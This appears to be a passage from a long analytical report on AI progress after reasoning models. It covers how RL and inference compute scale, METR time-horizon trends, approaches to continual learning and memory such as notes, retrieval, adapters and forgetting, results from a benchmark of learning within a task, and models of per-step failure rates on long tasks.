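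Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model in which an answer has two stages:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

A model solves a problem by picking a strategy and then using it to produce an answer. RL makes the strategies that work in training more likely on any problem that resembles the training problems. This improves performance when those strategies suit the new problem, but hurts it when the problem needs a different strategy, because RL has made that strategy less likely. For example, practice at deriving exact answers could plausibly help a model calculate taxes but make it worse at writing a tactful letter.

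Developers saw something similar in their own models. During one stage of R1's development, RL for reasoning raised its AIME score from 59% to 74% but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to users' requests, from 77.0 to 73.2. OpenAI's raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for math, coding and data analysis, but not for some tasks that mainly involve language. Later training can reverse such losses, as it did for R1. Still, "two to three times faster" describes progress on checkable problems, and nobody has an equally good figure for other tasks.

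### The cheap years of RL

Developers had enough compute for the faster trend partly because RL initially used almost none. For example, a developer might use 1 unit of compute on pretraining (the main training on text) and 0.01 on RL, then increase RL compute tenfold every year while keeping pretraining the same.

| Year | RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total over the previous year |
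|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 4 | 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds almost nothing to the total training budget. By year 2, RL uses as much compute as pretraining, and from then on a tenfold increase in RL means an almost tenfold increase in the total budget. Growth in RL compute then has to slow to roughly fourfold a year, the rate at which the total budget grows.

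Real developers increased RL compute faster than the table shows. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1, with ten times as much RL compute. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI cites estimates of about 20% for R1 and below 1% for one of Nvidia's reasoning models, so the starting points varied widely. By July 2025, according to Ord, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November of that year, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

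### Ord's estimates of how efficiently RL scales

Ord also argues that RL is an inefficient way to use compute once it takes a lot of it. In the two charts from the launch of o1, increasing thinking time by a factor of 100 raised accuracy on the AIME from roughly 20% to 80%, while increasing RL compute by the same factor raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from RL was about half as large, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

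Later models roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 had ten times as much RL as o1 and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third of o3's tokens. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it did.

Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord estimates that the same improvement takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. He also estimates that by November 2025 developers had already scaled up RL compute by a factor of about a million while at most doubling their total training costs. Another increase of that size would multiply total training costs by something like a million, which is infeasible. He expected RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning before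 "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

These rates allow a rough check on Epoch AI's result. If 6 OOMs of RL are worth 2 OOMs of training compute, each OOM of RL is worth a third of an OOM of training compute. Tenfold growth in RL every four months is 3 OOMs a year, equivalent to 1 OOM of training compute. Adding that to a background trend of about 1 OOM a year doubles the rate of progress, which is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range even before counting longer thinking. Once RL can grow only fourfold a year, its contribution drops to 0.2 OOM and the total to 1.2. The inputs are imprecise and come from different sources, but the result suggests that RL was growing fast enough to explain much of the acceleration and can't keep contributing as much at the same efficiency.

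Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind the factor of 10,000 are thin. Ord estimates slopes from a few points on company charts, and other details of the training could have affected them. The reply also objects that the charts lack numbers, but Ord cites a labeled version that confirms the hundredfold range. A better RL method can change the slope considerably, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. The reply also points out that RL lets models complete some tasks they couldn't have completed before, however long they thought.

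Khatri and colleagues have much better data, though on smaller models. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and found that, for a fixed model and set of problems, the success rate $R$ follows an S-shaped curve in compute $C$:

$$R - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which a run achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, a run achieves 91% of the possible gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at a hundred times. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results at 100,000.

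A given RL recipe can improve a given model only up to a ceiling, which fits the stock view, but better recipes and larger models raise that ceiling. In one experiment, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a large effect for such a small change. Most of the other adjustments tested only made the model approach the same ceiling sooner. A developer who hits the ceiling can therefore look for another improvement like the precision fix or start again from a better base model, and neither requires a millionfold increase in RL.

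### The limits on thinking time

Running costs limit how far inference can be scaled up. Early reasoning training added perhaps 1% to the cost of training a model, according to Ord, while thinking 30 times as long multiplied the cost of running it by 30. Large AI companies were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so the increase was not a minor expense.

Epoch AI's more optimistic reply has some support. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, thanks to better chips, smaller models and more concise reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, but that December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, but the cost of reaching that score still fell about threefold in eight months. At a five- to tenfold annual decline, it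 would take one and a half to two years to offset a 30-fold cost increase.

Falling inference costs make existing abilities cheap, but they don't by themselves sustain the faster rate of progress at the frontier. If the compute needed per task grows tenfold every few months and the cost of that compute falls tenfold in a year, spending per task still rises steeply. Inference compute can keep growing, but not as fast as it could when models had barely started to use it.

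### The slowdown that had not arrived by late 2026

The early-2026 forecast of a slowdown applied this reasoning to the time horizon. A later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024. By early 2026, results from recent models suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months. The forecast was that it would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027.

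Two years at the faster pace produce nearly seven doublings of the time horizon, compared with about three and a half at the old pace. Even if the slowdown came exactly as forecast, time horizons would stay about ten times longer than on the old trend. The temporary speedup would then have the same lasting effect as a single jump worth about two years of progress at the old rate.

That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. A full return to the old pace by the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely, though the forecast also allowed for 2027. The trend is a weaker test of Ord's expectation that cheap RL would soon end, because it can stay fast for reasons unrelated to adding more RL.

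Several such reasons are plausible. Developers may have found RL methods that improve faster with compute and plateau at a higher level. They may also have moved compute from experiments to final training runs, which took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. This shift can increase the compute for final runs less than tenfold, even if experiments shrink to almost nothing. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining, so better base models are probably contributing again, and GPT-6 Astra's results without written reasoning also suggest this. AI help with research, which METR examined at Anthropic, may also have contributed.

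Of the three models of unhobbling, the new scaling input fits reasoning best. A single level shift can't explain why progress was two to three times faster afterward. Developers also don't seem to have needed a steady supply of unrelated fixes, since much of the progress from o1 to o3 came with ten times more compute for the same kind of training. Reasoning opened up two inputs that had barely been used, and both could grow unusually fast for a while.

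If RL reached the scale of pretraining around the end of 2025, its contribution should have begun to shrink in 2026, yet the overall trend stayed fast. Either something else made up the difference, or RL became much more efficient. More efficient RL would give some support to the view that unhobbling is a recurring source of progress, because improvements like the precision fix are changes that take little compute and get more out of a model, and developers would have to keep finding them.

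## Memory and continual learning as the next handicap

RL has made models much better at long tasks, but a model that has just spent 12 hours on one is no better at the next. An employee who prepares a company's accounts in January will usually prepare them faster in February because they have learned where the problems are. A model starts February with the same weights it had in January, and unless someone has saved information for it, it will repeat its mistakes. Aschenbrenner listed missing memory as a handicap in 2024, and developers have only partly fixed it. How they fix the rest is a good test of whether the gains from unhobbling are one-time or recurring.

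### Why a deployed model doesn't learn from its work

Training adjusts a model's weights, but developers freeze them before release. If a user then tells the model that an answer was good, the comment enters the context for that conversation but doesn't change the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, compares this to the film *Memento*, whose main character can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

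Developers have reasons to keep the weights frozen. A model that updated after every conversation would be easy for malicious users to corrupt, and even well-meaning users could gradually make it forget its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. To make this measurable, let $P_n$ be a system's average score on a new task from some job after it has done $n$ earlier tasks from the same job, each in a separate session. What it has learned is then

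$$G_n = P_n - P_0$$

A continual learner's $G_n$ keeps rising as $n$ grows. A good one improves after a handful of tasks, as people do, without getting worse at other work. Using new tasks prevents the system from repeating a saved answer, and separate sessions exclude anything it forgets when a conversation ends.

This definition doesn't specify where the system must store what it learns. A model with frozen weights could qualify if it kept excellent notes, and much of the disagreement is about whether notes can be good enough.

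### Keeping more in the context window

The simplest way for a model to remember something is to keep it in the context. For each token it reads, the model calculates two lists of numbers in every attention layer, called a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. To write a new token, it calculates another list, called a query, compares it with all the stored keys, and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. It can therefore use an exact detail from hundreds of pages earlier without any further training.

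Models learn quickly within a session. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described writing an essay with a model, one passage at a time. The model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote those paragraphs and showed it the results. It then began to make good suggestions. When the session ended, it lost everything it had learned about his style.

The cache is the first obstacle to making the context long enough to hold six months at a job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model's cache grows by 320 kilobytes with each token. Its weights are 70 billion 16-bit numbers learned from 15 trillion tokens, so they hold about 0.075 bits per training token, 35 million times less. A million tokens of context would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice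 the 140 gigabytes the weights take up, and every user would need a separate cache. Newer designs compress the cache or attend to only part of it, so the memory and computation needed will probably fall a good deal. But an hour of video already takes about a million tokens, and six months of office work include many hours of looking at a screen.

A second obstacle is that performance deteriorates as the context gets longer, as Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than the ones users give it. That cause sounds fixable, though training on very long contexts is expensive.

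When the context is full, coding agents usually rely on compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the session and continues from that. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

### Writing notes and finding them again

Notes take up far less room. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a setup that many programmers already use. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, such as the company's preference for communicating in German, which stay in its context from then on. It also writes detailed documentation to disk and searches it when necessary.

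Another common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits past text into passages and scores each one against the current question, either by shared words or by similarity of meaning. It then adds the few highest-scoring passages to the model's context.

The essay estimates how long the short memories could keep accumulating. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens, needs half of it for the current task, and does ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of memories. The other half then fills up in 50 days. If the model adds only 1,000 tokens a day, which is still several hundred words to remember permanently, that half lasts 500 days. Space therefore seems a manageable problem, at least for mostly text-based work.

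Using the notes well is harder. One failure is irrelevant recall, where a model brings up a memory unrelated to the question. According to the essay, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, treats any note at the start of its context as important and keeps mentioning it, while Claude ignores notes that don't apply. Writing good notes is also difficult, because the model has to work out which of the things it knows came from the session and which a fresh copy of it would already know. It then has to guess how that copy will interpret a few words of advice.

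Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built a benchmark to find out which parts of memory work. It has 2,071 questions about histories of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens, which the agent receives piece by piece. The questions test four abilities:

- retrieving a particular fact, for example from a long series of conversations
- learning a new task from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories
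- understanding a whole text, for example by summarizing a novel
- replacing old facts with later ones that contradict them

None of the tested agents mastered all four abilities, whether they kept everything in context, used RAG or managed their own memory over several rounds of searching. RAG, for example, may find a single fact easily but miss an answer that depends on the whole history, because it retrieves only the passages that match best. The last of the four abilities gets harder when facts depend on each other. To say where somebody's spouse died, an agent may have to notice that a later passage changed who the spouse was and then look up the right person.

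The benchmark tests memory more than the ability to learn a job. Sorting messages into categories is a modest skill, and the agents read histories written for them, so they didn't have to learn from their own work.

Patel's main objection to notes is that some skills can't be written down. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away after the first mistake, and giving written instructions to the next beginner. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated the example and argued that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people by writing text files for the next session.

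The comparison is convincing for physical skills and for matters of taste, such as which moment of an interview will make a good clip. It is less convincing for work whose rules people can write down. A model that reads notes on a company's accounts also knows more than a beginner, since it learned accounting in training and lacks only the details. Patel makes an exception for software engineering because so much of it is already text.

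Models may also get better at taking notes with practice. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes an RL task in which a model finishes a job and writes notes, which a new copy then uses on other jobs. The reward is based on how well all the copies do, with a penalty for long notes. About one job in ten would be unrelated to the notes, so that the model learns when to ignore them. The author hadn't tried this, but it needs no new kind of training.

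### Changing the weights

A model could also learn as it did in training, by updating its weights. The knowledge would then take up no context, and the model could use it without looking it up. But updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large language models.

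A model with only two weights can show why it happens. Suppose its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and it has learned $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, which correctly gives 2 for the input $(1, 1)$. Now it has to learn that the input $(1, 0)$ should give 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only $w_1$ and raises it to 3. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would have given both answers correctly, so the model had enough capacity. It went wrong because nothing in the new training reminded it of the old example.

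The most successful remedy for forgetting is to mix old training examples in with the new ones. Other methods discourage changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Both approaches reduce forgetting, but Dorovatas and colleagues still describe a trade-off between keeping old abilities and learning new ones. Networks that go through many rounds of training can also lose some of their ability to learn.

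A popular alternative leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapted model replaces a grid of weights $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow grid, $A$ is a short, wide one, and training changes only those two. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. A company can keep a separate adapter for each job, and removing one restores the original model exactly.

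Adapters are too small to make big changes to a model. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but would never turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Each adapter is also tied to one base model. When a developer releases a better model, each customer has to retrain its adapter, whereas a text file of notes still works.

Even if models didn't forget, they would lack data. They can learn from a few examples in context but need vastly more to learn through their weights. Patel cites Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, as a product that does update its weights from use. It learns one thing, which suggestions people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. A month of one accountant's corrections is a tiny amount of data by comparison, and the lessons may apply to only one company.

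A technique called on-policy self-distillation tries to get more out of such a session. It trains the model without the session in its context to make the same predictions as the model with it:

$$L = \sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $c$ is everything from the session, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. Training reduces $L$, which gradually moves what the model learned in context into its weights. Nobody has to define a reward, and the model gets feedback on every token, while ordinary RL gives it one score at the end. But if the model makes a mistake early in an answer, the feedback on the rest concerns a path that the better-informed version would never have taken. The method also can't teach the model anything it failed to learn in context.

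Patel has a more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, in which the model would build simulations of its work and practice in them. He cites EfficientZero, a program that played dozens of imagined games for each step of a real Atari game. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably have beaten a human novice. Atari games are much easier to simulate than a company.

Google researchers have tried changing the model's design. Their Titans architecture attaches a small memory network to a frozen core, and the memory updates its own weights when the input is surprising. Nested Learning gives a model some layers that change immediately and slower ones that hold older knowledge. The model built this way has at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the model probably just forgets "a little bit less".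 Google also didn't test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings.

Dorovatas and colleagues argue that the three routes should work together. In their design, a model learns quickly through its context and a long-term store, then occasionally replays the stored experience and trains the most useful parts into its weights. This resembles a common account of human memory, in which the brain records events quickly and consolidates them more slowly, often during sleep. They propose the design without experiments, so their main contribution is to explain why no single route has been enough.

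### How fast agents learn within a task

The best measurements of learning from experience come from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026). Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning (39), software (36), optimization (19), professional work such as finance and law (19), formal mathematics (13) and games (8). The tasks took human experts 57 hours on average and up to 320 hours.

Agents have at least 12 hours for each task. For feedback, they can run their own tests as often as they like, and they can submit their work to a separate judge, which tries it on hidden cases and returns a score or comments. ByteDance ran five models three times on each task, and its experiments took about 38,000 hours in total. The table shows the average of the best scores so far, out of 100.

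| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but more and more slowly. Opus gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. The averages closely follow a log-sigmoid curve, the S-shape that Khatri and colleagues found for RL, with time in place of compute:

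$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, the agent reaches half of it at $t_{\text{mid}}$, and $\beta$ again sets the steepness. The curve also fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks, though only two models did the longest runs. When ByteDance fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted scores up to hour 12 with a typical error below one point.

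ByteDance calls this a scaling law and explains it with a simple theory. A task consists of many small units of progress, and each unit that the agent has unlocked helps it unlock related ones. If $x$ is the share unlocked so far, then

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t} = \beta\,x\,(1 - x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to discover. The equation combines the two views of unhobbling within a single task. The factor $x$ represents the benefit of earlier discoveries, and the factor $1 - x$ represents what is left of a finite stock, whose depletion eventually outweighs that benefit.

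The fit is less remarkable than it sounds because a best score so far can never fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps and plateaus in individual runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390, so this particular formula isn't well established, although the diminishing returns are.

A rising best score could also come from luck, since an agent with more time can make more attempts. ByteDance checked this on 17 tasks by giving Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six fresh two-hour runs, and keeping the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the fresh runs 36.1, so experience added about 7 points. On 42 tasks, Opus with a million tokens of context also beat Opus with 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12, even though both could save files.

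In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which improved its best score by 0.1 points or more. General changes to its signal processing stopped helping early on. The judge's comments showed that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the weakest part, so it concentrated on those, and their score rose from 64 to 89 within an hour.

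### The three-month doubling

*EdgeBench* also compares models released since September 2025. To separate learning from prior knowledge, ByteDance chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts all scored around 7 points out of 100. It then measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. A line through the leading models gives a doubling time of about three months. Newer models didn't consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions improved the score.

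That is about as fast as METR's time horizon has been growing, and the two trends may well have the same cause. A model that is better at programming also learns more from a failed test. Choosing tasks on which the models' first attempts score equally reduces this problem but can't remove it, because some of the knowledge a model needs only becomes useful after the first attempt. The doubling can't last on these tasks, since a model that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93.

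More importantly, none of this is continual learning as defined above, because all the learning took place within one run and stayed in the agent's context and files. ByteDance didn't test whether an agent that had finished one task did better on the next, so the study gives no value for $G_n$. Continual learning requires an agent both to learn something useful from a day's work and to retain it, and the study does show that models are rapidly getting better at the first.

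### Patel's bottleneck and his change of mind

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and the main reason large companies weren't getting more out of AI. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use models for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them 5 out of 10. Unlike his human editors, the models didn't improve with practice. He thought AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar jobs if AI progress stopped at that point. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, and expected a "broken early version" first.

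Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that models differ from people in degree. He said they were worse at judging whether they had done something well and learned less from each experience, but were improving at both. He suspected that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would handle Patel's podcasting tasks, and that nobody had made this easy to use because developers had more pressing problems. He thought models failed at software tasks mostly for reasons other than a lack of learning on the job.

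In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) turned his complaint into an argument about what AI companies believed. He pointed out that developers were paying for environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that there would be no point in teaching these skills in advance if developers were close to an AI that learned like a person. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that expected such an AI in three years would still want a product that could use Excel this year.

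Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. An AI that good would have to learn on the job or not need to, so his new forecast implicitly makes the 2032 date at least two years earlier.

Patel still thinks the handicap is real, and complains that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, but he has changed his mind about how long it will last. AI research, like mathematics, has many goals that a computer can check, and he thinks models can make progress on these by trying huge numbers of ideas and combining results from neighboring fields. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many of its ingredients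 were already known. If continual learning needs a similar combination of known ideas, a model that can't learn on the job might still find it.

A co-author of AI 2027 had made nearly the same argument in reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job like a human by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research needed to get there. Patel's new position therefore depends on that acceleration and provides little independent evidence about how hard continual learning is.

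### Sutton and Javed's more basic objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed think today's models are missing something more basic, and they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the term "continual learning" shouldn't be necessary, since "all learning is continual". He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

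Their reasoning starts from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore only an approximation, and the agent has to keep updating it as its circumstances change. No amount of training in advance can replace this updating. They consider synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, "a big mistake".

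Much of this is hard to dispute, since a model has to deal with things that won't be in any training set, such as a company's private records and next year's software. But a frozen model with accurate notes can also keep up with a changing world, as long as it can interpret what it reads, so the hypothesis doesn't require an agent to update its weights. The hypothesis would favor Sutton and Javed's approach if the world changed in ways that made the model's basic skills obsolete, or if the notes became too numerous to use.

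Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. The algorithm regularly resets a small number of a network's least useful units, which keeps the network able to learn. But losing the ability to learn is a different problem from losing old knowledge, so the algorithm may not cure forgetting. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

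If Sutton and Javed are right, continual learning isn't a handicap in the sense used here, because no small fix could add it. A model with only a quarter of intelligence would have to be replaced. The gains from unhobbling language models would then be a one-time stock that ran out well short of human ability, though AI could still progress by other means.

### The case that notes will be enough

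At the other extreme, *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models can do without weight updates. In its account, notes and documentation supply the information a particular job requires, while greater intelligence comes from the next model, which arrives within months, inherits the old notes and rewrites them more concisely. It argues that people don't become more intelligent during their careers either, and that releasing new models every day or every hour would be practically the same as continual learning.

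Several people close to the field agree at least in part. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks scaling up existing systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". Mowshowitz thinks models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Douglas predicted that developers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, complaints from Patel, a demanding user, suggest that he isn't satisfied.

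The argument is strongest for facts and weakest for skills that are neither facts nor general intelligence. An experienced editor isn't necessarily smarter than a new one and might struggle to write down what they know. A new model won't have that knowledge unless it was in the training data. Patel also objects to the wasted computing power. He estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models. None of that use currently improves the models, although deployment is where they would learn which mistakes they make in real jobs.

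### What a solution would imply for unhobbling

Suppose somebody publishes a method next year that lets any model learn from a month's work as well as a person does. Developers would apply it to every later model, and nobody would have to solve the problem again. This would look like a large gain from a finite stock, and the trend would show a level shift.

The gains might continue, because the method would make experience a new input to scale. Copies of a model could pool what they learned in thousands of different jobs. In 2025, Patel thought such an AI might become superintelligent quite rapidly without further improvements to its algorithms. But a Dwarkesh Podcast reader quotes a later passage in which Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. Patel suggests that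 the gains could follow a power law in the number of copies at work. If, for example, the error rate fell in proportion to $N^{-0.1}$, going from a thousand copies to a million would only halve it. The number of copies could grow very fast for a few years, but not once AI was already doing most of the available work.

Gradual progress seems more likely than a single breakthrough. Patel expects continual learning to develop as in-context learning did, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He pictures an AI at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or down, with the base model then learning from the successful weeks.

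Gradual progress supports the recurring view only if it comes from fixes that add more to better models than to worse ones. If models handle notes better simply because they are more intelligent, the gain belongs to the background trend and no fix was involved. *Prosaic Continual Learning* offers some support for the recurring view, since it argues that early memory features worked badly because models weren't yet good enough to use them. On that account, the handicap is old, but the fix becomes more valuable as models improve.

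Comparing one long run with six fresh starts could directly test whether better models gain more from memory. *EdgeBench* made this comparison only with Opus 4.8, which gained about 7 points from accumulated experience. If GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, also gained about 7 points in the same experiment, memory would probably add a similar amount to every model. If it gained only 1 or 2, better models would be getting more out of the same memory, as the recurring view predicts.

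## Reliability and judgment on long tasks

An agent with a perfect memory can still fail a long task because of one early mistake. If it misreads a column of dates on the first day of a week-long analysis, everything it builds on that column will be wrong. Longer tasks offer more chances for such mistakes, so unreliability looks like an obvious next handicap to fix.

Unreliability may not be a handicap in the same sense as missing memory, though. A model either has a calculator or lacks one, whereas its error rate can fall a little with every round of training, without anyone inventing a fix. If time horizons have grown mostly because errors have gradually become rarer, that growth is poor evidence that developers keep finding new handicaps to remove.

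### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failure ruins the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Raising per-step reliability to 99.9%, a change few users would notice on a single step, raises the chance of finishing to 90%.

The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate, the average number of fatal errors per hour of work, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. Divide a task of length $t$ into $n$ short steps, so that each has a chance $\lambda t/n$ of going wrong. As the steps get shorter, the chance of success approaches a simple exponential:

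$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n \to e^{-\lambda t}$$

The time horizon $h$ is the length at which this chance is one half:

$$e^{-\lambda h} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.69}{\lambda}$$

In this constant-failure-rate model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If each generation of AI makes half as many fatal errors as the last, the horizon grows exponentially without any new kind of fix.

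Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon would mean one fatal error per 85 minutes of human work. The 27 hours that METR reported for the best public models in November 2026 would mean one per 39 hours. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months requires the failure rate to fall about tenfold a year. Better base models, more RL or a dozen separate fixes could all produce that decline, and the formula can't be used to tell them apart.

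### What the 80% horizon reveals

Under the formula, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length $\ln(1/0.8)/\lambda$, or about $0.22/\lambda$. Its 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, whatever the agent's $\lambda$.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon was only about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Later models don't fit any better. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio between a fifth and a sixth. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% (later revised to about 12) and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of less than a tenth.

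The difference matters to anyone who needs a dependable agent. The table shows how long a task can be at each success rate for an agent with a 10-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's S-shaped curve with the one-fifth ratio.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, one-fifth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 47 minutes |
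| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

So agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant rate predicts, given how well they do on long ones. One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. An agent might be most likely to go wrong at the start, when it interprets the instructions and chooses an approach, and fairly safe after that. A common way to model this is

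$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success and $k = 1$ gives the constant rate. A one-fifth ratio needs a $k$ of about 0.7, which means that the failure rate ten hours into a task is half the rate one hour in. Improvements are then worth more than before. Halving the failure rate at every point multiplies the horizon by $2^{1/k}$, or about 2.7, instead of 2.

The other explanation is that some tasks are harder than others, while the failure rate stays constant within each task. Suppose an agent averages one fatal error an hour on half of its tasks and one every 25 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon is then 2.4 hours and its 80% horizon is 29 minutes. This is the same one-fifth ratio, so the ratio alone can't show which explanation is correct.

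Fithian's results favor a mixture, or at least count against a constant failure rate. If the rate were constant, an agent that succeeds at 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed at only $0.9^{15}$, or 21%, of 30-minute tasks, which are fifteen times as long. Yet Fithian found the longer tasks hardly more difficult. In this range, what a task involves seems to matter more than how long it takes.

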